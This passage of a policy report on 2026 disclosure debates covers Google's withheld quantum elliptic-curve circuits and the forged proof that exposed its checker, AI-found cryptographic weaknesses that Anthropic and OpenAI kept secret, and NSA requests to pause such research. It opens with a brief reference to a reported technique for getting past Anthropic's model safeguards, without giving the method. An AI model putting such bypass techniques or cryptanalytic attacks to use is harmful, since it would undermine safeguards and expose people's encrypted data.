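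Anthropic then trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have threatened the stock market listing. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The US government had thus begun to influence when companies released models, although Congress had not yet given it a clear procedure for doing so.

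Glasswing's partners had a short head start. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the April announcement. A month after that release, maintainers had fixed only about one in seven of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. In October Anthropic acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough. The company began offering free, regular scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help the people who protect power grids and water systems.

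## Google's quantum attack on elliptic curves, 2026: a proof without the circuits

Glasswing's partners could start repairing software as soon as the model found a flaw in it, but replacing a type of encryption that much of the internet depends on takes years. In March 2026, Google researchers announced that a future quantum computer could break one such type with far fewer resources than experts had thought. They published what resources the attack would need, kept the attack's design secret, and offered a cryptographic proof that the design existed.

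### What the attack threatens

Elliptic-curve cryptography, like RSA, is a kind of public-key cryptography. Each user picks a secret number and uses it to compute a public key, which is a point on a mathematical curve. Computing the point is easy, but no ordinary computer can feasibly work back from the point to the number. Secure websites, messaging apps, electronic passports and software updates rely on that difficulty. So do Bitcoin and Ethereum, where anyone who recovers an owner's secret number can spend the owner's money, and no bank can reverse the payment.

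In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could recover the number. Such a machine stores information in qubits and changes it through basic operations called gates. A quantum circuit is the sequence of gates that carries out a calculation, much like a program on an ordinary computer. Physical qubits are error-prone, so engineers plan to combine hundreds of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. The number of logical qubits a circuit needs determines how large the machine must be, and its running time depends largely on how many Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive type of gate, it uses.

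Existing quantum computers typically have only hundreds of physical qubits, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026), so none can run the attack. The estimate of the computing resources it needs still matters, because organisations compare it with hardware progress to decide how soon they must change their encryption. If the estimate is too high, they may start too late. The US standards agency NIST published quantum-resistant replacements in 2024. The US government plans to finish switching by 2035, and Google aims to do so by 2029.

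*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers and three outside co-authors, describes two quantum circuits for attacking elliptic curves. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. On a larger version of Google's current hardware, either would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate.

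At an assumed speed of about 15 millionths of a second per Toffoli gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. An attacker could do half the work before seeing the victim's public key, which leaves about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker might be able to redirect the money before the payment is recorded.

### Why Google withheld the circuits

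Craig Gidney, who designed the new circuits, expected to publish them in full, as Google's team had done with its earlier attacks on RSA. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls finding the improvement about a year before June 2026 and then meeting "pushback on the wisdom of publishing" for the first time. He put the chance that a code-breaking machine could exist within years at between 10% and 50%. If one arrived that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their encryption in time, and a detailed design might help attackers more than defenders.

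The compromise was to publish a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits existed. Gidney needed little persuading because he had always wanted to publish one. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote that Google had "engaged with the U.S. government" before the release, and urged other teams to use the same method. They did not say whether officials had asked Google to withhold anything, and Gidney did not say who had pushed back.

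The team presented its decision as a form of coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC and Google's own Project Zero set deadlines for disclosure, but the team gave no date for releasing the circuits. It argued that researchers often wait longer to publish when a flaw is hard to fix. Bitcoin is an extreme case because up to 2.3 million dormant coins are in vulnerable accounts, and many of their owners may have lost the keys needed to move them.

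Babbush and colleagues included a proof because they worried that publishing the estimates without evidence might itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. The proof also let Google claim priority without sharing the work, which suited a company that builds quantum computers. The authors declared that, when the paper first appeared, none of them had bets on a fall in cryptocurrency prices. Some owned cryptocurrencies, including ones that use quantum-resistant encryption.

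### What the proof shows and what it hides

The proof concerns the step of the attack that takes the most computation, adding two points on the curve. An ordinary computer can simulate this step, so Google could test its circuits without a large quantum computer.

1. Google published a program that tests circuits, and ran it on its own secret circuit.
2. The program computed a hash to identify the circuit. It also derived 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself, so that Google could not choose inputs the circuit happened to handle well.
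3. The program simulated the circuit on every input, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates.
4. Other software converted the record of this run into a short proof that anyone can check without seeing the circuit.

If a circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be less than 0.99^9,024, or under 1 in 10^39. The attack tolerates a few errors, so a circuit with an error rate below 1% is accurate enough. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the proof sets a limit of 2.7 million Toffoli gates per addition. The attack performs 28 additions, each with about 200,000 extra gates, for a total of roughly 81 million, which is within the 90 million Google announced.

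Google keeps the arrangement of the gates secret but discloses the circuit's size and a few general features of its design, which recent published attacks share. The proof does not cover the figures of 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes. Those depend on assumptions about future hardware, which other scientists have to judge as they would in any other paper.

### The forged proof

On 2 April the security consultant Ivezic told a mailing list, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, that such a proof was arguably stronger than peer review for this kind of claim. Less than two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof for a nonexistent circuit that was supposedly even better.

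Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how the company exploited flaws in Google's original checking program, which accepted a doctored file and miscounted the resources it needed. The forgery claimed 1,164 qubits, slightly fewer than Google's best circuit, and no Toffoli gates at all. Experts would have recognised zero as absurd, but the same trick could have produced a believable number.

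Google corrected the program, and Babbush and colleagues released a revised paper on 15 April. Trail of Bits accepted that the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims. Until the correction, however, a valid proof did not establish that its author had a real circuit. Trail of Bits concluded that these proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof software. It also credited Google's openness about the checking program, without which it could not have found the flaws. Ivezic's comparison with peer review therefore left out the need for someone to review the program.

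### Schrottenloher's matching circuits

On 1 June, about nine weeks after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits of similar size in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), together with the code. The circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher mentions Google's reasons for secrecy but does not take up that debate, and follows the field's earlier practice of making results fully reproducible.

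Others soon did better. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved a circuit for the same step. The table compares circuits for one addition, but small differences mean little because the teams count resources somewhat differently.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Design public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
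| Google, fewer gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| ECDSA.Fail, version suited to the full attack (published September) | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

Ivezic (2026) reports in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* that by October an open design used only 893 qubits and stayed within Google's published gate limit.

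Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and was not surprised. The team had expected someone to uncover the secret within the year, partly because Google had already published the main idea. Four months before the announcement, a Google paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm had explained how to multiply numbers using fewer qubits. Multiplication is also the most demanding part of adding points on a curve, and Schrottenloher had read the earlier papers. Reviewing only the new manuscript could not have prevented this, since the useful information was already in print.

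Gidney also argues that such proofs would fail even without a leak of this kind. Announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, and in a field as small as quantum computing, the announcement could easily multiply the number working on it by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists can be a large part of finding it. A proof also tells criminals or hostile governments whom to threaten for the details. Two months after Google had urged other teams to copy its method, Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

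### Whether the announcement sped up the search

Google's proof is a clear example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Google withheld the design but told competitors that a better circuit existed and exactly how good it was. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, judged that the secrecy "backfired". The best evidence for this view is a public contest that, Gidney wrote, organisers were creating as a direct result of Google's paper. Its results soon surpassed Google's.

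The announcement may have mattered less to Schrottenloher, who had already co-written a paper that year on reducing the qubits needed for the same attack. A Chinese team released its own qubit-saving design only days after Google's announcement, too soon for the announcement to have prompted the work. Several specialists were therefore already looking for improvements, though nobody can say when one of them would have matched Google without a target. Schrottenloher's result was not a fully independent rediscovery, because Google had published the target and part of the method.

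Whether secrecy backfired also depends on the alternative. The announcement probably brought the open circuits forward compared with silence, but it delayed them by about nine weeks compared with full publication, which would have given everyone the design on the first day and the contest a better starting point. Nine weeks is of almost no use when the machine that could run the attack is years away, and withholding the circuits kept other scientists from examining or building on them for a time. On this evidence, Gidney's conclusion is right for attacks of this kind, because defenders got the warning from the published estimates and would have got it just as well from an open paper.

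### Fission, silence and what other laboratories did

In December 2025, three months before the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicted in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that researchers would at some point stop publishing such estimates. He compared the situation with March 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and sent the answer only through military channels, although Frisch had published openly on fission a year before.

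Aaronson then changed position. When an attack on RSA that needed fewer qubits appeared in early 2026, the cryptographer Nadia Heninger argued that her field had debated this for decades and had settled on publishing, often after a wait of about 90 days. Aaronson gave that argument as the reason for leaning towards disclosure in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*. Google's proof reminded Aaronson of the fission comparison, and security experts again objected. Aaronson summarises their view in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*: "the answer is that you publish". Aaronson also doubted that hiding the circuit would help for long once other groups knew it existed.

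Two differences weaken the comparison with 1940. Frisch and Peierls kept their estimate of the critical mass secret, whereas Google published its estimate of the quantum computer needed for the attack and withheld only the method. Knowing the critical mass also would not have helped the public defend itself against an atomic bomb. Owners of computers and cryptocurrencies can protect themselves by changing their encryption, and they can use an accurate estimate to judge how urgent that is.

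Other companies have so far preferred openness. On the same day as Google, a group from the California Institute of Technology and its new company, Oratomic, released a design for a machine that might break elliptic-curve encryption with as few as 10,000 physical qubits. They argued that withholding it would slow the field, and that governments and industry needed credible figures to plan with. Quanta Magazine found that some key details were still vague. IonQ, which sells quantum computers, later published its own plan for an attack that would take less than 26 days on 20,000 qubits. These companies also have a commercial reason to publish, since such figures suggest their machines will soon be powerful.

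Justin Drake, an Ethereum Foundation researcher who co-wrote Google's paper, expects more secrecy. "From now on, assume state-of-the-art algorithms will be censored," Drake wrote, as quoted in realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"*. Drake thought researchers might censor themselves for moral or commercial reasons, or because of government pressure. Bankless' *Justin Drake Puts Quantum "Q-Day" Odds at 50% by 2032* reports that Drake described the proof itself as academic censorship. Drake nevertheless later co-wrote the paper on the open contest.

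Ivezic (2026), in *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, agrees with Gidney that open publication is better but thinks lawyers and security officials will learn a different lesson. Google failed to keep its secret because it gave competitors an exact target and a trail of earlier papers, so the next laboratory may decide to announce nothing. Ivezic had heard rumours that companies were already hiding results but could not confirm them. The open papers of 2026 cannot rule this out, because a laboratory that hides a result leaves the same public record as one that has found nothing. Ivezic, whose firm advises clients on changing their encryption, recommends that they stop waiting for the next paper and work to the deadlines that regulators and customers have already set.

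## AI-found weaknesses in encryption, 2026: some published, some withheld

By October 2026, open designs had overtaken the circuits Google kept secret. Meanwhile, AI models had begun to find weaknesses in encryption, and the companies that ran them had to decide what to publish. In July, Anthropic published an attack on a signature scheme that nobody used yet. In November, it published work on the mathematics behind new, quantum-resistant standards. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found weaknesses in encryption already in use and would keep their methods secret.

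### HAWK, a candidate nobody used

A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. In 2022 NIST invited designs for additional signature schemes that would resist quantum computers, and by May 2026 nine candidates remained. One of them, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the researcher who guided it did not specialize in the relevant mathematics.

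Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and also gave advance copies to the US government and to companies. On 28 July it published a full paper with working code and announced the result on NIST's public mailing list. The next day, according to The Hacker News, the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK because any straightforward repair would make it uncompetitive.

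This publication is easy to defend. NIST runs such contests to find flaws before anyone depends on a design, and eight other candidates remained. Anthropic's code worked only against a small version of HAWK meant as a research target, and the versions meant for real use were still impractical to attack. There was nothing to patch, so the designers could use the four to eight weeks' notice to check the result. Anthropic got a striking demonstration of its model, though the designers lost their contest entry.

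On the same day, Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Cryptographers routinely publish attacks on weakened ciphers to learn how much safety margin the full versions have. This attack does not break full AES, and even against the weakened version it would need an impossible amount of data. The model found the method in about a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

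Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model finds a weakness with immediate real-world effects. It did not answer the question, but hoped that academics, governments and industry would work this out together.

### The November papers on lattices

HAWK is one of many schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two of NIST's quantum-resistant standards also use lattices: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. The US government was already urging organisations to adopt these standards, so a serious flaw in them would have undermined the planned replacement for today's encryption.

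Anthropic showed its results to several outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November. CIRG released its verdict the same day, so readers did not have to judge the danger from Anthropic's account alone. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new attack does not threaten the standards at present. The attack needs a large quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits. The best earlier attacks need far less computation and were already well out of reach.

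The result matters because making a scheme larger could add much less security than designers expected. If breaking a scheme of size n takes 2^n steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 squares the number of steps. If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, which is roughly the kind of growth Anthropic found, the same doubling multiplies the number of steps by only about 131,000. These simplified formulas leave out the enormous factors that make the real attack impractical. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep the relevant size fixed at 256 and gain security by adding components, so the formulas can't be used to judge how easy those two schemes are to break.

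CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether improvements would ever make it practical. It still welcomed the research and advised organisations to keep switching, because a quantum computer could break their existing encryption with far fewer resources. It recommended using the strongest available settings and combining schemes based on different mathematics, and it wanted standards bodies to provide more alternatives. These measures take time to put in place, so an early public warning helped defenders, and attackers could not yet use it.

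CIRG also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their models and how much effort they had spent on each. A serious attack that fails is evidence that a system is sound, but outsiders seldom hear about such failures. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, had to infer them. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he took the lattice papers as reassuring, reasoning that the companies were evidently testing the new standards and had found nothing better. His inference holds only if the companies had published their best result.

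### The weaknesses that stayed secret

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and CISA, the NSA said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies endorsed the call to switch. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and also saw no immediate threat.

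On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

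| | HAWK, July | Lattice papers, November | Withheld findings, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| System in use? | No | Yes, and spreading | Yes |
| Replacement available? | Eight other candidates, besides existing standards | Some, but CIRG wants more | Yes, but switching can take years |
| How practical is the attack? | It works on a small test version | It is far beyond any foreseeable computer | Undisclosed; officials see no immediate, widespread threat |
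| Who learned of it before the public? | HAWK's designers, academics, the US government and industry | Several outside cryptographers | The US government and at least one other company |
| What did the companies publish? | The method and working code | The method | Only that weaknesses exist |

Anthropic published attacks on AES and ML-KEM, which are both in use, so a system being in use doesn't explain why other attacks were withheld. The published attacks were far from practical, and the withheld ones appear to be more serious. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports for Axios that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei names no source for this, and the companies have not confirmed it.

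Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy point out in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (EFF, 2026) that defenders have a replacement, but they need time to install it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to spend several years switching their own systems and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Some devices have encryption built into their hardware, so their owners may have to replace them. The NSA warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. New encryption cannot protect those recordings, so publishing a practical method of breaking the old encryption could do harm even after everyone had switched. HAWK did not pose this problem because it had never protected anyone's messages.

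Both companies withheld the dates and so gave up, at least for now, a public claim to have been first, which the field values. They still advertised in the statement that their unreleased models could do this kind of work. Withholding the dates also keeps rivals from learning how quickly the models made progress.

### What the warning gave away

Unlike Google's announcement in March, the December announcements gave no figures and did not name the weakened system, but outsiders soon tried to identify it. Advice on what to replace first can hint at what is weak, and within hours Valsorda had compared the NSA's new advice with its earlier rules and concluded that the most likely candidates were common forms of elliptic-curve cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA had told operators to remove several methods not approved for government use, including some that protect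 ordinary websites.

Other hints, none of which amounts to confirmation, came from people who knew more or claimed to. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier passed on a similar claim about one elliptic curve from a source he considered reliable, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. Rumours had circulated before the official warning. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings.

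Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that official silence encouraged panic. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. NIST (2026) issued a short statement on 3 December that, by Soghoian's account, named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. It promised a faster timetable for retiring older encryption. Soghoian fears that organisations will now rush an upgrade that needs years of planning and testing, and take important systems offline by mistake.

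Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply after the NSA's announcement. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, writes that some people online believed banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The companies' statement of 5 December was partly meant to calm them.

Naming the affected systems would have helped engineers decide what to replace first, but it would also have shown other researchers where to look, which is the attention hazard Bostrom describes. As a compromise, the officials recommended replacing everything that a quantum computer could eventually break. This advice is safe whichever system is weak, but an organisation that cannot replace everything at once still has to guess where to start.

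### The requested pause and the proposed rules

The government's private requests are harder to establish because nearly every account of them depends on unnamed sources. On 6 December Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The sources said Google's research had almost stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI referred it to the joint statement, which does not mention a pause.

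VandeHei reported on the same day that the administration had asked the companies to pause, but that it was "unclear if all did". A New York Times report from a few days earlier covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a second-hand summary by Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA wanted any further work to go to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. All three accounts describe a request from the NSA or the administration, but they are less consistent about how far each company complied.

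Anthropic showed the lattice papers to cryptographers in mid-November, weeks after it had reportedly paused its research. If the report is right, the pause either did not cover that work or allowed the company to publish what it had already finished. The second possibility would resemble the 2012 pause in H5N1 research, which stopped experiments but not publication.

VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause leaves fewer secret results to steal, but it does not protect the models, and a thief who obtained one could use it to search for the same weaknesses.

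Reuters' two sources also described rules that the NSA had proposed to AI companies:

- People in the industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography research.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly said they are strengthening safeguards against the use of their models to develop attacks on common encryption, a step like the second. The other two would go further than the voluntary review of the 1980s, which gave the NSA neither advance access nor a veto.

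The clearances might be the most disruptive, because governments have rarely used them to restrict theoretical research. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, so they would have to seek exemptions or reserve key projects for Americans. One of the sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

### Open research or government control

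Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she distinguishes such caution from slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because capable researchers have tried to break it and failed. If the companies with the strongest models stop trying, nobody will learn which of the new standards deserve that trust. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but CIRG's request for reports of failed attacks rests on the same reasoning.

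In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Daniel Castro (2026) of ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute, adds that the NSA is a poor choice of gatekeeper. He cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 proposal for encryption hardware to which the government would hold the keys. Matt Blaze, an outside researcher, found a serious flaw in it. Castro also cites the NSA's secret influence over a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST withdrew after former NSA contractor Edward Snowden's leaks. Both cases show why outsiders should be able to check the agency's advice, but they do not show that a pause in research would fail, since neither involved one. Seeing new weaknesses first would also help the NSA break foreign codes, not just protect American ones.

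Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and kept them secret. Nobody without access to classified information can say. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If it doesn't, the proposed rules would require companies to tell the NSA what they find, with no established procedure for deciding when the agency must tell everyone else.

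In a podcast interview quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Sam Altman argued that the government was right to decide how companies do this research and "who sees what when", because people who design new encryption have to look for attacks on it, and those attacks may also work on older systems. If he is right, Goldwasser's distinction between discovery and disclosure offers less protection than it seems to, because defensive research can itself produce a dangerous result that someone might leak or steal. Altman's company, OpenAI, also has reasons to stay on good terms with officials, who had already asked it to limit one of its models. A pause that also binds its main American rivals does little harm to its competitive position against them.

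Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also supports government control, because he thinks someone has to decide and the government is best equipped to. His case is persuasive partly because he is frank about the drawbacks. He estimates that a pause would gain between a few months and two years. During that time defenders will not know what is about to break, and they will find it harder to persuade others to prepare. Models will also keep improving, so the companies could find many attacks quickly once they resumed. Mowshowitz would accept all this if the consequences of a discovery were bad enough, but outsiders cannot judge that while the findings are secret.

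Both sides have to consider that someone else may find the same weaknesses. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would do the research Americans could not. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which lends his argument some support. But they have not said whether they found the same weakness or how much time passed between the discoveries, and both have unusually strong models.

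Estimates of how long China would need vary widely. A Reuters source mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, expects Chinese open-weight models to make such discoveries in six to nine months and doubts that their users would report them. Mowshowitz thinks it will be closer to twelve months. He also thinks China would quietly use a discovery for espionage, so the victims might never know.

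If Anthropic and OpenAI had made their discoveries by October 2026, someone in China would match them in January 2027, between April and July, or in October, depending on which of these estimates is right. The two companies plan to finish switching their own systems by the end of June. They would be safe in time on the longest estimate but not on the shortest. Organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably take longer to switch.

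Given these dates, withholding the methods is easier to justify than pausing the research. Publication would give attackers the methods immediately, while defenders can start replacing their encryption without seeing the methods. A pause would leave rivals free to continue and stop the research at the companies most likely to warn the public. A pause makes sense only if the danger of theft is high, and the companies and the NSA have not published the evidence others would need to judge that danger.

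## Would someone else have published it? Evidence on priority and rediscovery

Withholding an attack on encryption gives defenders time only until a rival finds it. Researchers since Joliot-Curie have gone further, arguing that withholding a result is pointless because others will find it anyway. This argument depends on how likely rediscovery is, whether it comes before defenders are ready, and whether the new finder would publish or misuse the result. There is good evidence on how often people make the same discovery, less on how soon they make it, and very little on what they then do with it.

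### How often scientists make the same discovery

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at almost the same time, one of several examples in Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of independent discovery. By 1961 Robert Merton had collected 264, according to lecture slides by the economist Carolyn Stein. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton suggested that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people turn to the problem.

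Merton also held that every discovery could in principle have several discoverers, so that a discovery with only one needs a special explanation. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling this hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". A list of multiple discoveries cannot establish it, because the list leaves out every discovery that nobody repeated. Publication also keeps us from seeing whether other scientists would have found the same result, since they usually stop looking once it is in print. Merton argued indirectly, as Brooke describes in the London Review of Books, that scientists must have competitors because they worry so much about priority, and that a single discoverer is the one who got there first. But this worry shows only what scientists believe about their competitors.

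In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) used citation records instead of lists to identify multiple discoveries. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same older work, so that later authors cited the new paper instead, and treated these papers as multiple discoveries. Their results support Merton's view that breakthroughs depend more on their time than on individual genius. But some discoveries had far more finders than would be expected if many scientists each had a small, equal chance of making a given discovery. An average rate of rediscovery is therefore a poor guide to any one result. Two papers that displace the same work may also contain different findings, and only one of them may be dangerous.

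### What it costs to come second

The best measurements of competition come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to a shared database, which keeps it hidden until about the time of publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same structure before either version becomes public, neither can have copied it from the database.

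*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two teams had both nearly finished work on the same structure. These races involved about 5% of all projects. That share understates how often others would eventually have found the same structure, because it leaves out teams that were further from finishing.

The losing team was 2.6% less likely to publish. Its paper was nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, and the journal's average prestige, measured by citations, was 0.19 standard deviations lower. The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's, but still received 44% of the two papers' total. Most of the citation loss came from appearing in a less prominent journal.

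Junior and little-known scientists lose more when someone else publishes first. Citations to a beaten scientist's later work fell by 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%. Junior researchers therefore have more reason than established ones to resist delaying publication, as Szilard recognised when he proposed extra pay for young physicists.

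Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen to a finished paper.

| | Biologists' estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing if beaten | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost if beaten | 59% | 21% |

Structural biologists overestimated their chance of being beaten to publication by a factor of nine. This weakens Merton's inference that scientists who worry about being beaten have many competitors. It also means that an author who says a rival is about to publish may sincerely believe it and still be wrong. Other fields may differ, since a protein has one correct structure and two teams studying it can easily reach the same answer.

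In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model scientists who must choose between improving a project and publishing before someone else does. The model predicts that the projects with the highest potential attract the most competitors and are therefore the most rushed. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that, in the protein data, teams in the most competitive races uploaded results two months faster than teams working on less sought-after proteins, and that the faster teams' work was of significantly lower quality. If dangerous results follow the same pattern, researchers with the most rivals will also spend the least time consulting anyone about the risk.

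### Two estimates for software flaws

Vulnerabilities are easier to count than scientific discoveries, because vendors keep records of who reported them. They also matter to governments, which sometimes keep a flaw secret so that their spies can use it. This leaves the government's own citizens exposed if an adversary is likely to find the same flaw.

The research institute RAND obtained records of more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had found and disclosed. The median share was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days. They estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. A quarter last less than about eighteen months, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years.

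*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rediscovery rates among 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four open-source products. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. More than 60% of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. An earlier version of the study had put the rate at 15% to 20% a year, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. The team revised it after finding that some of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting a flaw twice.

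The estimates differ mainly because the studies measured different things. RAND measured how often the public found flaws that one skilled group already knew about. That group chose flaws for their value in attacks and may have used methods that others did not. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two people reported the same flaw to its vendor, including flaws that automatic tools could find. About 60% of RAND's flaws were in closed-source software, while Herr and colleagues studied only open-source software. RAND's data are confidential, so nobody else can check them. The chance of rediscovery is probably closer to RAND's rate for a flaw found through months of specialised work, and closer to the higher rates for one found with a common tool.

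Both studies miss anyone who finds a flaw and keeps quiet, such as a criminal or a foreign intelligence agency. Herr and colleagues could also see duplicate reports only until a fix appeared, because few people report a flaw after that. The true rediscovery rates are therefore probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

### More duplicates since AI joined the search

Language models seem to have made rediscovery much more common. Willy Tarreau is a developer who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he said that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and that most of the new ones were correct. He also said that every day the team saw two people find the same bug using similar tools, which "never happened before".

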